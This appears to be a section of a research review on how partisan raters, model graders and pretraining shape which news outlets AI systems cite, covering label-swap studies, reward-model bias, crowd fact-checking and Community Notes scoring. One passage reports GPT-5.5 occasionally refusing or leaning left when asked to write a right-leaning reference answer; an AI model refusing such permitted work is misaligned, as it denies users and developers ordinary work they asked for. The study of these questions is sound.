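Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far, in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users, 90% of them Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. Each user preferred whichever answer to a survey question had the most support in their party, according to Pew Research Center surveys. The training adjusted the models directly from these preferences, without a separate reward model.

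The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differed widely. The two copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. Some of those differences may be random, since the researchers did not train pairs of models on identical feedback to see how often they would still disagree. But in all five runs of each model, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave more Democratic answers on average, which chance can't easily explain.

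With gentler training, the two Qwen copies differed on only 3% of the questions. Mixing the feedback from both groups also reduced the difference. In a smaller Qwen model, it fell from 32% when the copies learned from separate groups to 4% when both learned from the same mixed population.

A further experiment closely resembles the example with liberal-sounding and conservative-sounding questions. The researchers trained each model on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, but labelled every training example with the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3–4% and GPT-OSS was inconsistent. Balanced feedback can therefore still teach a model to give users the answers their party prefers, at least when the training data labels their party. But the researchers ran the experiment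 only once per model, and the labels were much plainer than the hints in an ordinary question.

No published study seems to have trained a model on partisans' ratings and then measured which outlets it cites. Törnberg and colleagues used simulated users and multiple-choice opinions, and their models had no sources to choose from. The idea that partisan raters could change a model's citations comes from combining their result with experiments in which real people preferred news from their own side's outlets.

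Researchers could test it directly by adapting the same design. They would replace the survey options with pairs of answers that differ only in whether they cite CNN or Fox, collect votes from real Democrats and Republicans, and train one copy of a model on each group's votes. They would give both copies the same articles for new questions and count how often each copy cited each outlet. A third copy, trained on votes for the same answers with the publishers' names removed, would show how much of any change came from the names.

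Finding that a finished AI system favours one side's outlets would not show that raters caused the preference, because it could have come from the system's search engine or from the text it learned from before any rater saw its answers. That text can shape how models handle citations. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) looked at sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked as needing a citation. Nearly all the models selected those sentences for citation much more often than people did, which the researchers attribute to the models' training data.

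## Which sources language models already prefer

Language models favour some publishers over others, and this affects AI answers in two ways. When a system searches the web, the model chooses which of the retrieved pages to cite. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers understand this choice less well than the rankings of ordinary search engines. Language models also increasingly grade answers in place of people, as they did in training DR Tulu. A grader that rated CNN as more credible than Fox News could give answers higher scores for citing CNN, much as a Democratic rater might.

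### Changing the outlet's name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports label-swap experiments on 12 models, most of them small. Khan and colleagues generated pairs of short articles that told the same news in different words and put an outlet's name on each. They asked each model to act as a news editor and pick the article that better met journalistic standards. The 60 outlets were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning in equal numbers. One topic, a concert cut short by rain, gave the models no political reason to prefer either article.

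If a model ignored the names, every outlet would win about half of its comparisons. The researchers used the standard deviation to measure how much the outlets' winning percentages varied. It would be about 29 percentage points for a model that ranked all 60 outlets and always followed its ranking.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3 | 10.7 | 19.0 |
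| Phi-4 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Mistral | 16.9 | 10.3 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. These figures clearly support that for Qwen and Llama, but the GPT and Mistral pairs show the opposite. When they left out the articles and asked only which of two outlets had higher standards, nine of the 12 models scored about 27 or more, which is close to a strict ranking. As with human readers, the outlet's name seems to matter less when there is an article to judge.

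The researchers then used real news from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles, with the outlets' names shown, hidden or swapped. Models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when the names were shown. They also chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so they were responding to more than the articles' politics. Smaller models mostly reacted less to the names.

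A model that has to pick one article may show a stronger preference than one that can cite several. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models that could cite more than one. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and asked for answers with citations. The left-leaning articles received between 52.5% and 55.3% of the citations, depending on the model (54.6% for GPT-4o). Human annotators checked 50 of the questions and nearly always found the two articles equally relevant, so relevance probably doesn't explain the difference.

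Removing the outlets' names left only a slight lean to the left, and swapping the names roughly reversed the original lean. The models knew the outlets' reputations well. GPT-4o could tell which side an article came from almost 100% of the time from the outlet's name alone, compared with 64% from the text alone, where guessing would give 50%.

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) shows a similar lean without swapping any source names. When ChatGPT and Claude used the ten outlets the researchers had selected, they mostly cited *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News. Gemini almost always cited something outside the list. This is weaker evidence about the effect of names, because the favoured outlets may have published more material on the claims.

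Telling models to be fair did not help. Khan and colleagues told them to set aside preconceived notions about news sources, which had little effect and sometimes moved choices further toward left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations, and the lean to the left grew in nearly every case. This may be because models asked to be neutral rely more on the outlets they associate with neutrality.

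These experiments used models that are now old, and most were small even at the time. If preferences tend to grow with model size, today's best models could have stronger preferences, but later training may have reduced them.

### Government agencies, newspapers and individuals

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts so that a real outlet's politics, history and record of accuracy wouldn't affect the results. They gave 13 models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version to accept. They then named a source for each table and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to each answer.

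Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. These are reasonable rules of thumb when nothing else is known about a source, and they show that a model's preference for certain sources need not be political.

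Repetition overturned this ranking. When two social media accounts gave one answer and a government agency gave another, every model favoured the social media answer. The average probability of that answer was about 34 percentage points higher than when one account disagreed with one agency. The increase came mostly from repeating the information rather than from adding a second source. Showing one account's table twice raised the probability by 30 points, while putting both accounts' names above a single table raised it by only 6.

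Web searches often return several copies of the same story. If models treat web pages as they treated these tables, a claim about concealed carry copied across many sites could outweigh a government report that appeared once. Asking models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. When Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repetition, and also used a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell by almost 80%.

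### When a model does the grading

Researchers found political leanings in reward models before general-purpose models were commonly used as graders. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

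The researchers then trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using material such as science questions and everyday facts. These models never saw human preference votes, and the researchers had removed the small amount of political content they found. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, though right-leaning statements did better on taxes. Differences in writing style seemed to explain the result for only one of the four datasets. These reward models are too old to represent current ones, and the statements did not cite sources.

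More recent work uses general-purpose models to grade political slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to treat the political left and right more alike. For each of about 500 topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote two answers, one subtly left-leaning and one subtly right-leaning. The Qwen model then wrote its own answer, which Gemini rated from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning).

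An answer at the midpoint earned 4 points, one at 2 or 4 earned 2, and one at either end earned 1. The researchers multiplied this score by 3 if the answer was helpful, by 1 if it avoided the question, and by 0 if it was unusable. A balanced answer therefore earned 12 points if it was helpful and 4 if it was evasive. The researchers also used another 500 prompts that asked how good or bad one side's policies or politicians were, and rewarded the model for answering these directly.

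The researchers tested the trained model on 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Its score for treating both sides in the same tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for tone and 87.6% for helpfulness. Under three other judges, the trained model's tone score fell as low as 45.2%, but the model still beat every model they compared it with.

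This method can pass on the grader's own idea of balance. Suppose the left-leaning reference answer is mildly slanted, at −2 on some true scale, and the right-leaning one is strongly slanted, at +4. The midpoint is then +1, so the method would reward the model most for answers that lean slightly right. If the left-leaning reference were more slanted than the right-leaning one, the model would learn to lean left.

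Phan and colleagues warn about this and tested four models as candidates to write the reference answers. At least 97% of the pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Grok differed clearly enough to use, but only 45% of GPT-5.5's did. When asked for a right-leaning answer, GPT-5.5 also occasionally refused or leaned left, mostly on topics involving race and identity. The check tested whether the answers differed and leaned in the intended direction, but it didn't establish that they were equally far from the centre. A language model did the checking, so it could have missed a leaning it shared.

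Even the exact midpoint between two political sides may be the wrong target for a factual question. Research on concealed carry leans against looser laws, so a grader might see an accurate summary of it as left-leaning and mark it down.

The outlets an answer cites could also affect its score for slant. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) asked models to classify news articles as left, centre or right. Adding an outlet's name moved the classification toward that outlet's reputation, and even invented names that sounded partisan had an effect. In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) found that models trained to detect political slant had learned to recognise the publisher. A grader might therefore place the Fox version of the concealed-carry answer further right than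 the CNN version, although the text is the same.

Park and Kim partly reduced the problem by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the instructions, until they were about five times as long and told the model to work through the article step by step. For a large Qwen model, a score for how consistently the shifts matched the outlets' politics fell from 0.61 to 0.09, but the average size of the shifts fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. The names still changed the model's judgments almost as much, but in less predictable directions. For a Gemma model, the shifts became much smaller but mostly kept their direction.

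Developers can balance human raters by recruiting from both parties, but balancing model graders is harder. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences ranked outlets in much the same order, regardless of which company had made the model. Averaging scores from several companies' models might therefore leave a shared preference in place. This similarity also makes agreement among model graders, as in the tests by Phan and colleagues, less reassuring.

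### Where the preferences come from

The similar rankings suggest that models pick up outlets' reputations in pretraining, when they learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the same websites. Some of that text has a political lean. *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that found a moderate liberal lean in the news outlets cited on English Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia could learn which outlets the site's editors rely on.

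Khan and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by counting how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large text collections. The counts did not predict the models' rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. The test rules out an effect of frequency alone, but what people wrote about each outlet could still matter, since a document can mention Fox's standards to criticise them.

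The preferences could also reflect real differences in quality. If the left-leaning and centrist outlets in these tests are more accurate on average, there is some reason to prefer them, and a reader with no political motive might do so too. Swapping labels can't show whether this explains the preferences of either models or people, and these tests did not match the outlets for accuracy. Khan and colleagues' left-leaning group included both the Associated Press and Salon, and their right-leaning group included both *The Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages and Breitbart News.

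*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), which tested which political perspective models preferred in articles they had written themselves, also acknowledges that one party's media might publish more biased material. In the Wikipedia study, the liberal lean remained after the researchers took the outlets' reliability into account, so quality probably doesn't explain all of that lean. None of the experiments on language models made the equivalent comparison between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equally good records.

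Human ratings are the third possible cause, and there is some evidence that training after pretraining matters. Khan and colleagues tested two models built on the same Llama base. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning written by its R1 model. On the matched articles, Meta's version scored 19.0 for the strength of its preferences and DeepSeek's scored 4.1. Later training can therefore greatly change how strong these preferences are, but the two versions differed in far more than human ratings, and the scores don't measure which side the models favoured.

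Park and Kim compared models before and after instruction training, and found that outlets' names had more effect on the later versions' ratings of how slanted an article was. But they didn't measure how credible the models rated the articles, and a model can rate Fox as right-leaning without rating it as less credible. Instruction training may also simply make models better at using whatever information is in the prompt.

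Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on true and false statements, without any preference votes, and the models still leaned left. This is evidence that raters' preferences don't fully explain the lean. An experiment by Törnberg and colleagues suggests that partisan feedback can still move a model's opinions, but they did not test preferences among sources.

A model could lean toward left-leaning and centrist outlets because pretraining text describes them more favorably, because they are more accurate, or because raters recruited online are often disproportionately liberal. Training a separate copy of the model on each party's votes would help isolate the raters' influence, especially if developers also ran a label-swap test before that training, since any preference already present then could not have come from those raters.

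## Balanced rater pools and the accuracy of crowds

Developers can choose a politically balanced pool of human raters so that neither party outvotes the other, but the pool could still be wrong about which sources deserve trust. Researchers have tested how well balanced groups judge news, mostly to help social media companies find misinformation. These groups are good at recognising disreputable outlets, but they are much less useful for choosing between CNN and Fox News.

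### Crowds rating news outlets

In January 2018, Facebook announced a plan to let readers rate the quality of news sources. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the idea in a study described in MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* They ran two online surveys of about 1,000 Americans each, asking people to rate their trust in 60 outlets from 1 to 5. About a third of the outlets were mainstream. The rest were either hyperpartisan sites, which give misleading accounts of real events, or sites that publish invented news.

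In one survey, Democrats gave mainstream outlets an average trust rating of 2.9, and Republicans gave them 2.3. Both parties gave hyperpartisan sites 1.8. Democrats gave fake-news sites 1.9, and Republicans gave them 1.7. Republicans trusted MSNBC more than Breitbart, and Democrats trusted Fox News more than Daily Kos, a left-wing site. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties equally, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

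The correlation is so high largely because both the public and the fact-checkers gave the disreputable sites very low ratings. Pennycook and Rand say this in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, which also says that the two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. Suppose two groups of judges both rate 20 mainstream outlets an average of one point above 40 disreputable ones, but within each category the groups' ratings are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The correlation across all 60 outlets would still be about 0.85, even though the two groups' views of mainstream outlets such as CNN and Fox were unrelated.

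Yang found in the *Search Arena* data that AI systems mostly cite reputable outlets, so raters of AI answers seldom face the kind of choice that crowds handle best.

### Raters who know their ratings matter

People may answer an academic survey honestly but rate strategically when they could help their own side. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* with 984 Americans, who each rated 30 of 89 news sites. They told half the participants that the results would go to Facebook so that it could show users more content from trusted sites.

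The gap between the parties' ratings widened slightly among people who had read this message. The parties moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the balanced ratings barely changed. Their correlation with fact-checkers' ratings was 0.868 without the message and 0.877 with it. In a pool of mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans, the extra partisanship would not have cancelled out.

Paid raters often know that they are helping to train an AI system, so this is a useful test for them too. But Epstein and colleagues note that people might take their influence more seriously if the platform itself ran the survey. A worker who judges hundreds of answers about guns might feel more powerful than someone who fills in one questionnaire, or more worried about losing the job for biased work.

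### Small crowds and fact-checkers

An outlet's reputation is only a rough guide to a particular article. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) therefore had people judge 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The 1,128 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each read the headline and opening of 20 articles, and half the participants also saw the publisher's web address. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

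The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The ratings of a balanced crowd of eight people who saw the publisher correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and those of 12 people who didn't see it correlated at 0.57. Neither figure differs significantly from 0.62. With 22 people who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62.

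This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than a single fact-checker's rating. A correlation of 0.58 with the average corresponds to roughly 0.50 with a single fact-checker, by a standard statistical correction.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) used a fairer comparison in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. Four journalists rated 368 articles, and the researchers measured how well panels of lay raters, or of the other journalists, predicted one journalist's ratings. About eight lay raters who had only read the article predicted these as well as one journalist did, but even 54 could not match two. When lay raters also had to search for evidence, about four matched one journalist and 16 matched three.

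Choosing raters by party made little difference to the accuracy of large crowds. In the study by Allen and colleagues, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, yet a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26. The same was true of crowds selected for political knowledge or for high scores on a test of analytic thinking. But selecting any of these groups roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers, which could save money. A developer who can afford about 26 ratings per item loses little accuracy by including both parties.

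Agreement with fact-checkers is not quite the same as accuracy, though. In the no-research version of the study by Resnick and colleagues, about four liberals together matched one journalist, while 18 conservatives did not. The liberals may have been better judges, or the journalists may have shared their bias. The researchers could not tell which, and the same doubt applies to the other comparisons with professionals.

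Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a less encouraging conclusion about crowds in *Moderating with the Mob*. For 39 days, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear leaning. About 90 Americans and a group of fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds agreed with the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, whether they were politically balanced or drawn at random.

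In *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), two of the researchers discuss the conflict with Allen and colleagues' results. Some of Allen and colleagues' articles came from mainstream outlets, whose articles people judge more accurately, and many were months or years old. Participants in the two studies also read different amounts of each article. A balanced pool of people rating AI answers could therefore do well on an old story that others have already checked and poorly on news from the same day.

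All these crowds did well only because researchers averaged several people's ratings of the same article. In *Search Arena*, only one visitor voted on each pair of answers. A reward model trained on such votes can average out individual quirks in how voters judge CNN, because the name appears in many pairs, but not in how they judge a claim that appears in only one.

### What averaging removes

A group's average can be accurate even when most of its members are wrong. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the error of a group's average differs from the average error of its members. If a jar holds 100 sweets and two people guess 80 and 120, each is off by 20, but their average is exactly right.

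Resnick and colleagues describe each judgment as the sum of three parts:

rating = truth + group error + individual error

Group error is how far a whole population of raters, such as liberals, is off on average. Individual error is how far each person departs from that group average because of things like fatigue or distraction. Averaging reduces individual error. If individual error has a standard deviation of 2 points, it will typically shift the average of 100 independent raters by only 0.2 points.

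Adding more raters from the same group does not reduce the error that group shares. A balanced pool removes this error only when the two sides' errors are equal and opposite.

| Errors on the two sides | Liberals' average error | Conservatives' average error | Error of a balanced pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and opposite | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Opposite but unequal | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Same direction, unequal | +1 | +3 | +2 |
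| Identical | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Resnick and colleagues' data contain both individual and group error. Among people who had searched for evidence, the correlation between two random raters' scores was 0.47, but the correlation between the average scores of two random groups of 18 was 0.94. When one group was liberal and the other conservative, the correlation was 0.88, so some disagreement between the sides remained after averaging.

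Liberals and conservatives also make some of the same mistakes. Epstein and colleagues' participants recognised only about 30% of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. A careful local newspaper that few raters recognise would therefore get low ratings from both parties, and balancing the pool would not correct them. Asking only people who know an outlet creates a different problem, because those who know a fake-news site mostly like it. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing raters some of an outlet's articles before they rate it.

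Raters may share other errors unrelated to politics. If raters from both parties are as reluctant to open links as *Search Arena*'s voters seem to have been, a reward model trained on a balanced pool's ratings will learn to give higher scores to answers padded with citations.

### Partisans who exchange estimates

Both parties can also be wrong in the same direction about a political fact. When people estimated the unemployment rate under Barack Obama, Democrats guessed too high and Republicans guessed even higher, so averaging the two parties' guesses still gave too high a figure. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola (2019) investigated whether people could correct such errors by seeing one another's answers, even when those answers came only from their own party.

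Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment and reanalyse its data in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. The 1,120 participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects. In the groups that exchanged answers, each person could revise their estimate after seeing the average estimate of peers from the same party. They gave three estimates in all.

*Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019) found that Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the truth, and closer to each other, without seeing the other party's answers. On average across the questions, a group's average estimate moved closer to the correct answer by about 33% of that answer's value, and individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. This is probably because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to change them less, so they drew the others toward the truth.

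Becker pointed out that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group hoping to stir up controversy might behave differently. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of exchanging estimates depends on both how the first guesses are distributed and how much a few people dominate the exchange. If raters all learned one supervisor's verdict before voting, they might copy the supervisor's mistakes.

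Preference comparisons also differ from estimates of unemployment. A person who sees that peers guessed 8% can move their own estimate partway toward that figure, but a rater choosing between two answers can't make a small adjustment. Nobody in these experiments exchanged opinions about which publisher to trust.

A developer might have a language model play partisans instead of recruiting them. Chuang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. When they told it only to act as a typical Democrat or Republican, the simulated parties differed, on average, in the opposite direction from real ones. Detailed life stories corrected the direction, but the gap between the simulated parties was still less than a sixth of the gap between real ones. Newer models may be much better, but a developer would have to compare them with real partisans to find out.

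### Equal numbers, unequal influence

Even if both sides have the same number of raters, the side with stronger feelings will have more influence on the result. Suppose half the raters favour source A with strength 1, and half favour source B with strength 2, measured in points of reward-model score as in the earlier 70–30 example. The first half choose B 27% of the time and the second half choose it 88% of the time. B's overall share is

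0.50 × 0.269 + 0.50 × 0.881 = 0.575

B wins about 57% of comparisons, which gives it a bonus of about 0.30 (the natural logarithm of 0.575 / 0.425). With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, fully optimised training would raise B's share of citations from 50% to about 95%. To split the vote evenly, the developer would need about 62 supporters of A for every 38 of B.

Something similar happens in Pennycook and Rand's figures. Republicans gave Fox News 3.2 and Democrats gave it 2.4, so its balanced average is 2.8. The balanced average for mainstream outlets is 2.6, because Republicans trusted them so little. Fox would score below the mainstream average only in a pool with more than about 64% Democrats. These ratings don't show that Fox is more accurate than the average mainstream outlet, and some of the others may have scored lower just because raters knew them less well.

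It isn't obvious that developers should correct for strength of feeling. One side might strongly distrust an outlet out of party loyalty, or because the outlet has published many false stories. Changing the numbers until the vote is even would remove the effects of both. A developer who wants a source's score to reflect its accuracy needs evidence about accuracy, which the votes don't provide. Bridging uses approval from both sides in a different way, but it doesn't provide that evidence either.

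### Finding both sides

Online recruitment tends to produce too many liberals. In the simplest version of the task, Resnick and colleagues had 184 liberal raters, 113 moderates and 107 conservatives. They balanced the ratings by taking 18 from each group for every article, so conservatives typically rated more articles each than liberals did. One person rated 352 of the 368 articles. A developer who reports equal numbers of people from each party may still have unequal numbers of ratings, particularly if raters choose which questions to answer.

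Weighting is cheaper than recruiting more Republicans, but it makes the results less precise. In a pool of 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans, counting each Republican 2.33 times gives the parties equal influence, but the weighted average is only about as precise as one from 84 equally weighted raters. With 95 Democrats and five Republicans, it is only as precise as one from 19. Weighting also assumes that the Republicans in the pool resemble those outside it, but five Republicans who label data for an AI company may not think much like other Republicans.

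Volunteers create a greater risk of manipulation than hired raters. Rand told ZME Science that if people can rate whatever they like, the only ones who bother may be those who want to manipulate the results. He was more worried that nobody would take part. Assigning articles at random, as Allen and colleagues did, makes an organised campaign much harder.

Developers usually have to rely on raters to report their own politics. Resnick and colleagues asked about both party and ideology, and counted people as liberal or conservative only if their two answers matched. They classed everyone else as moderate, so that group could include both a conservative Democrat and a person with no strong views. Paying extra for scarce conservatives, as Stray and colleagues did, could tempt some workers to claim to be conservative. Asking for people's politics well before offering the work would make this harder.

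Party labels are a poor guide to views on particular issues, so Stray and colleagues grouped participants separately for each issue. A developer can't recruit a pool that balances every combination of views, because 20 two-sided issues have more than a million combinations. It is more practical to ask raters their position on one issue, such as concealed carry, and weight their votes on that issue alone.

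Outside the United States, it may not be clear which groups to balance. In *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) had Dutch newspaper subscribers judge whether articles were partisan. About 47% of the raters placed themselves on the left and 19% on the right. When raters named an article's direction, they chose "progressive" more often than "left". The researchers considered adjusting for the raters' politics but kept the raw ratings because they weren't sure how to scale them.

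The Dutch parliament has more than a dozen parties. Giving each party equal weight in a rater pool would let the smallest count as much as the largest, while weighting parties by their votes could let a majority overrule everyone else. Allen and colleagues warn that their method benefited from America's two roughly equal parties. In a country with one large ethnic majority, the average rating could reflect that majority's false beliefs about a minority.

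Outsiders can judge a pool's balance only if developers publish enough about it. WebGPT's developers, for example, did not report their contractors' politics. A useful disclosure would give each side's share of the ratings on contested topics and explain how the developer measured raters' politics and weighted their votes. Developers could publish these totals without identifying anyone, but asking raters about their politics raises privacy problems. European Union law gives political opinions special protection as personal data, so a developer would normally need raters' explicit consent to record them.

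## Combining ratings by agreement across political groups

A developer whose raters lean to one political side, or who would rather not ask raters about their politics, can change how it combines their ratings. Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best-known system that does this. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under a post only if it gets enough support from people who usually disagree with each other. The system infers who usually disagrees from their past ratings, so raters don't have to state a party.

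### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so one political side could get a note shown without the other's support if it supplied enough of the raters. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule that replaced this one.

Their method, matrix factorisation, starts from a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0 if not, and nothing if the rater never rated it. The method then looks for the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells through this formula:

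predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how lenient rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints that runs from negative to positive. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The scale is inferred from which raters agree with each other rather than defined in advance, so it may also reflect disagreements that have little to do with party.

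A note's score is only the note term, i_n. The method penalises large values, and the penalty on the note term (0.15) is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.03). Therefore, if a note's support could come from either its quality or its viewpoint, the method attributes most of it to viewpoint.

Suppose 70 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 30 have a viewpoint of −1, and the baseline and leniency add up to 0.2 for everyone. With those penalties applied to each rating, three invented notes would score as follows.

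| Note | Helpful votes from the 70 | Helpful votes from the 30 | Share of votes | Note term | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Liked by both sides | 49 | 21 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Rated by one side only | 70 | No votes cast | 100% | 0.13 | 0.65 |

The first two notes have the same overall support. For the first note, which is one-sided, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.26 + 0.50 = 0.96 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.26 − 0.50 = −0.04 for the smaller one, close to the actual votes of 1 and 0. Viewpoint explains most of this pattern, so the note term stays low. Viewpoint can't explain the support for the second note, because both sides liked it equally. The third note has unanimous support but the lowest score, because only one side has rated it.

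In the published version, the system shows a note if its term is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if the term is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. Under these thresholds, only the second note would appear. If the pool were split 85 to 15, the one-sided note would have 85% support, which is enough under the old rule, but its term would be only about 0.25.

Apart from the penalties, the note term in this example is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.2. Strong support from one side can therefore make up for weak support from the other, which makes bridging closer to a balanced pool than its name suggests. A note that everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller group found helpful would score 0.43 and appear.

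The full procedure also ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It scores everything once, then drops raters whose early votes matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for note writers removed about half the raters and half the ratings. A developer who copied the filter could lose honest dissenters along with careless workers.

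X has since added other safeguards. One filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of data up to March 2026 by the think tank R Street. Under a rule in *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), part of X's documentation, a note faces a higher threshold if it is called incorrect by raters whose past votes made that unlikely. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's published code still uses a single scale of viewpoints, so a rater with mixed views, such as a Republican police chief who opposes looser carry laws, gets only one position on it.

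### Accuracy, speed and coverage on X

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In the first comparison, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Bridging also improved how helpful people found the notes, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The researchers had used this survey to choose their algorithm, and choosing an algorithm this way tends to overstate its advantage. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%, though the minimum score for including a note in this survey was lower than the threshold for publication.

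An independent study, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), found a less certain gain when it compared contributors before and after Twitter changed the rule on 28 February 2022. Ten evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so few notes, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.155). Contributors' ratings also split less clearly into two camps, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The programme was growing at the same time, so the new rule may not have caused these changes.

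The notes that X publishes seem fairly accurate, at least on some subjects. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) cites a study in which 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation were judged accurate. The system's designers chose to risk missing good notes rather than risk publishing bad ones.

Community Notes leaves many misleading posts without a visible note. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Some of those posts may never have had a good note to publish. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections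 that had the most votes, and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had published only two.

Published notes also arrive late. de la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note, but about half of a post's reposts happen within roughly six hours. X announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism of the delays, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). Such delays matter less to a developer who collects ratings for weeks before training a model.

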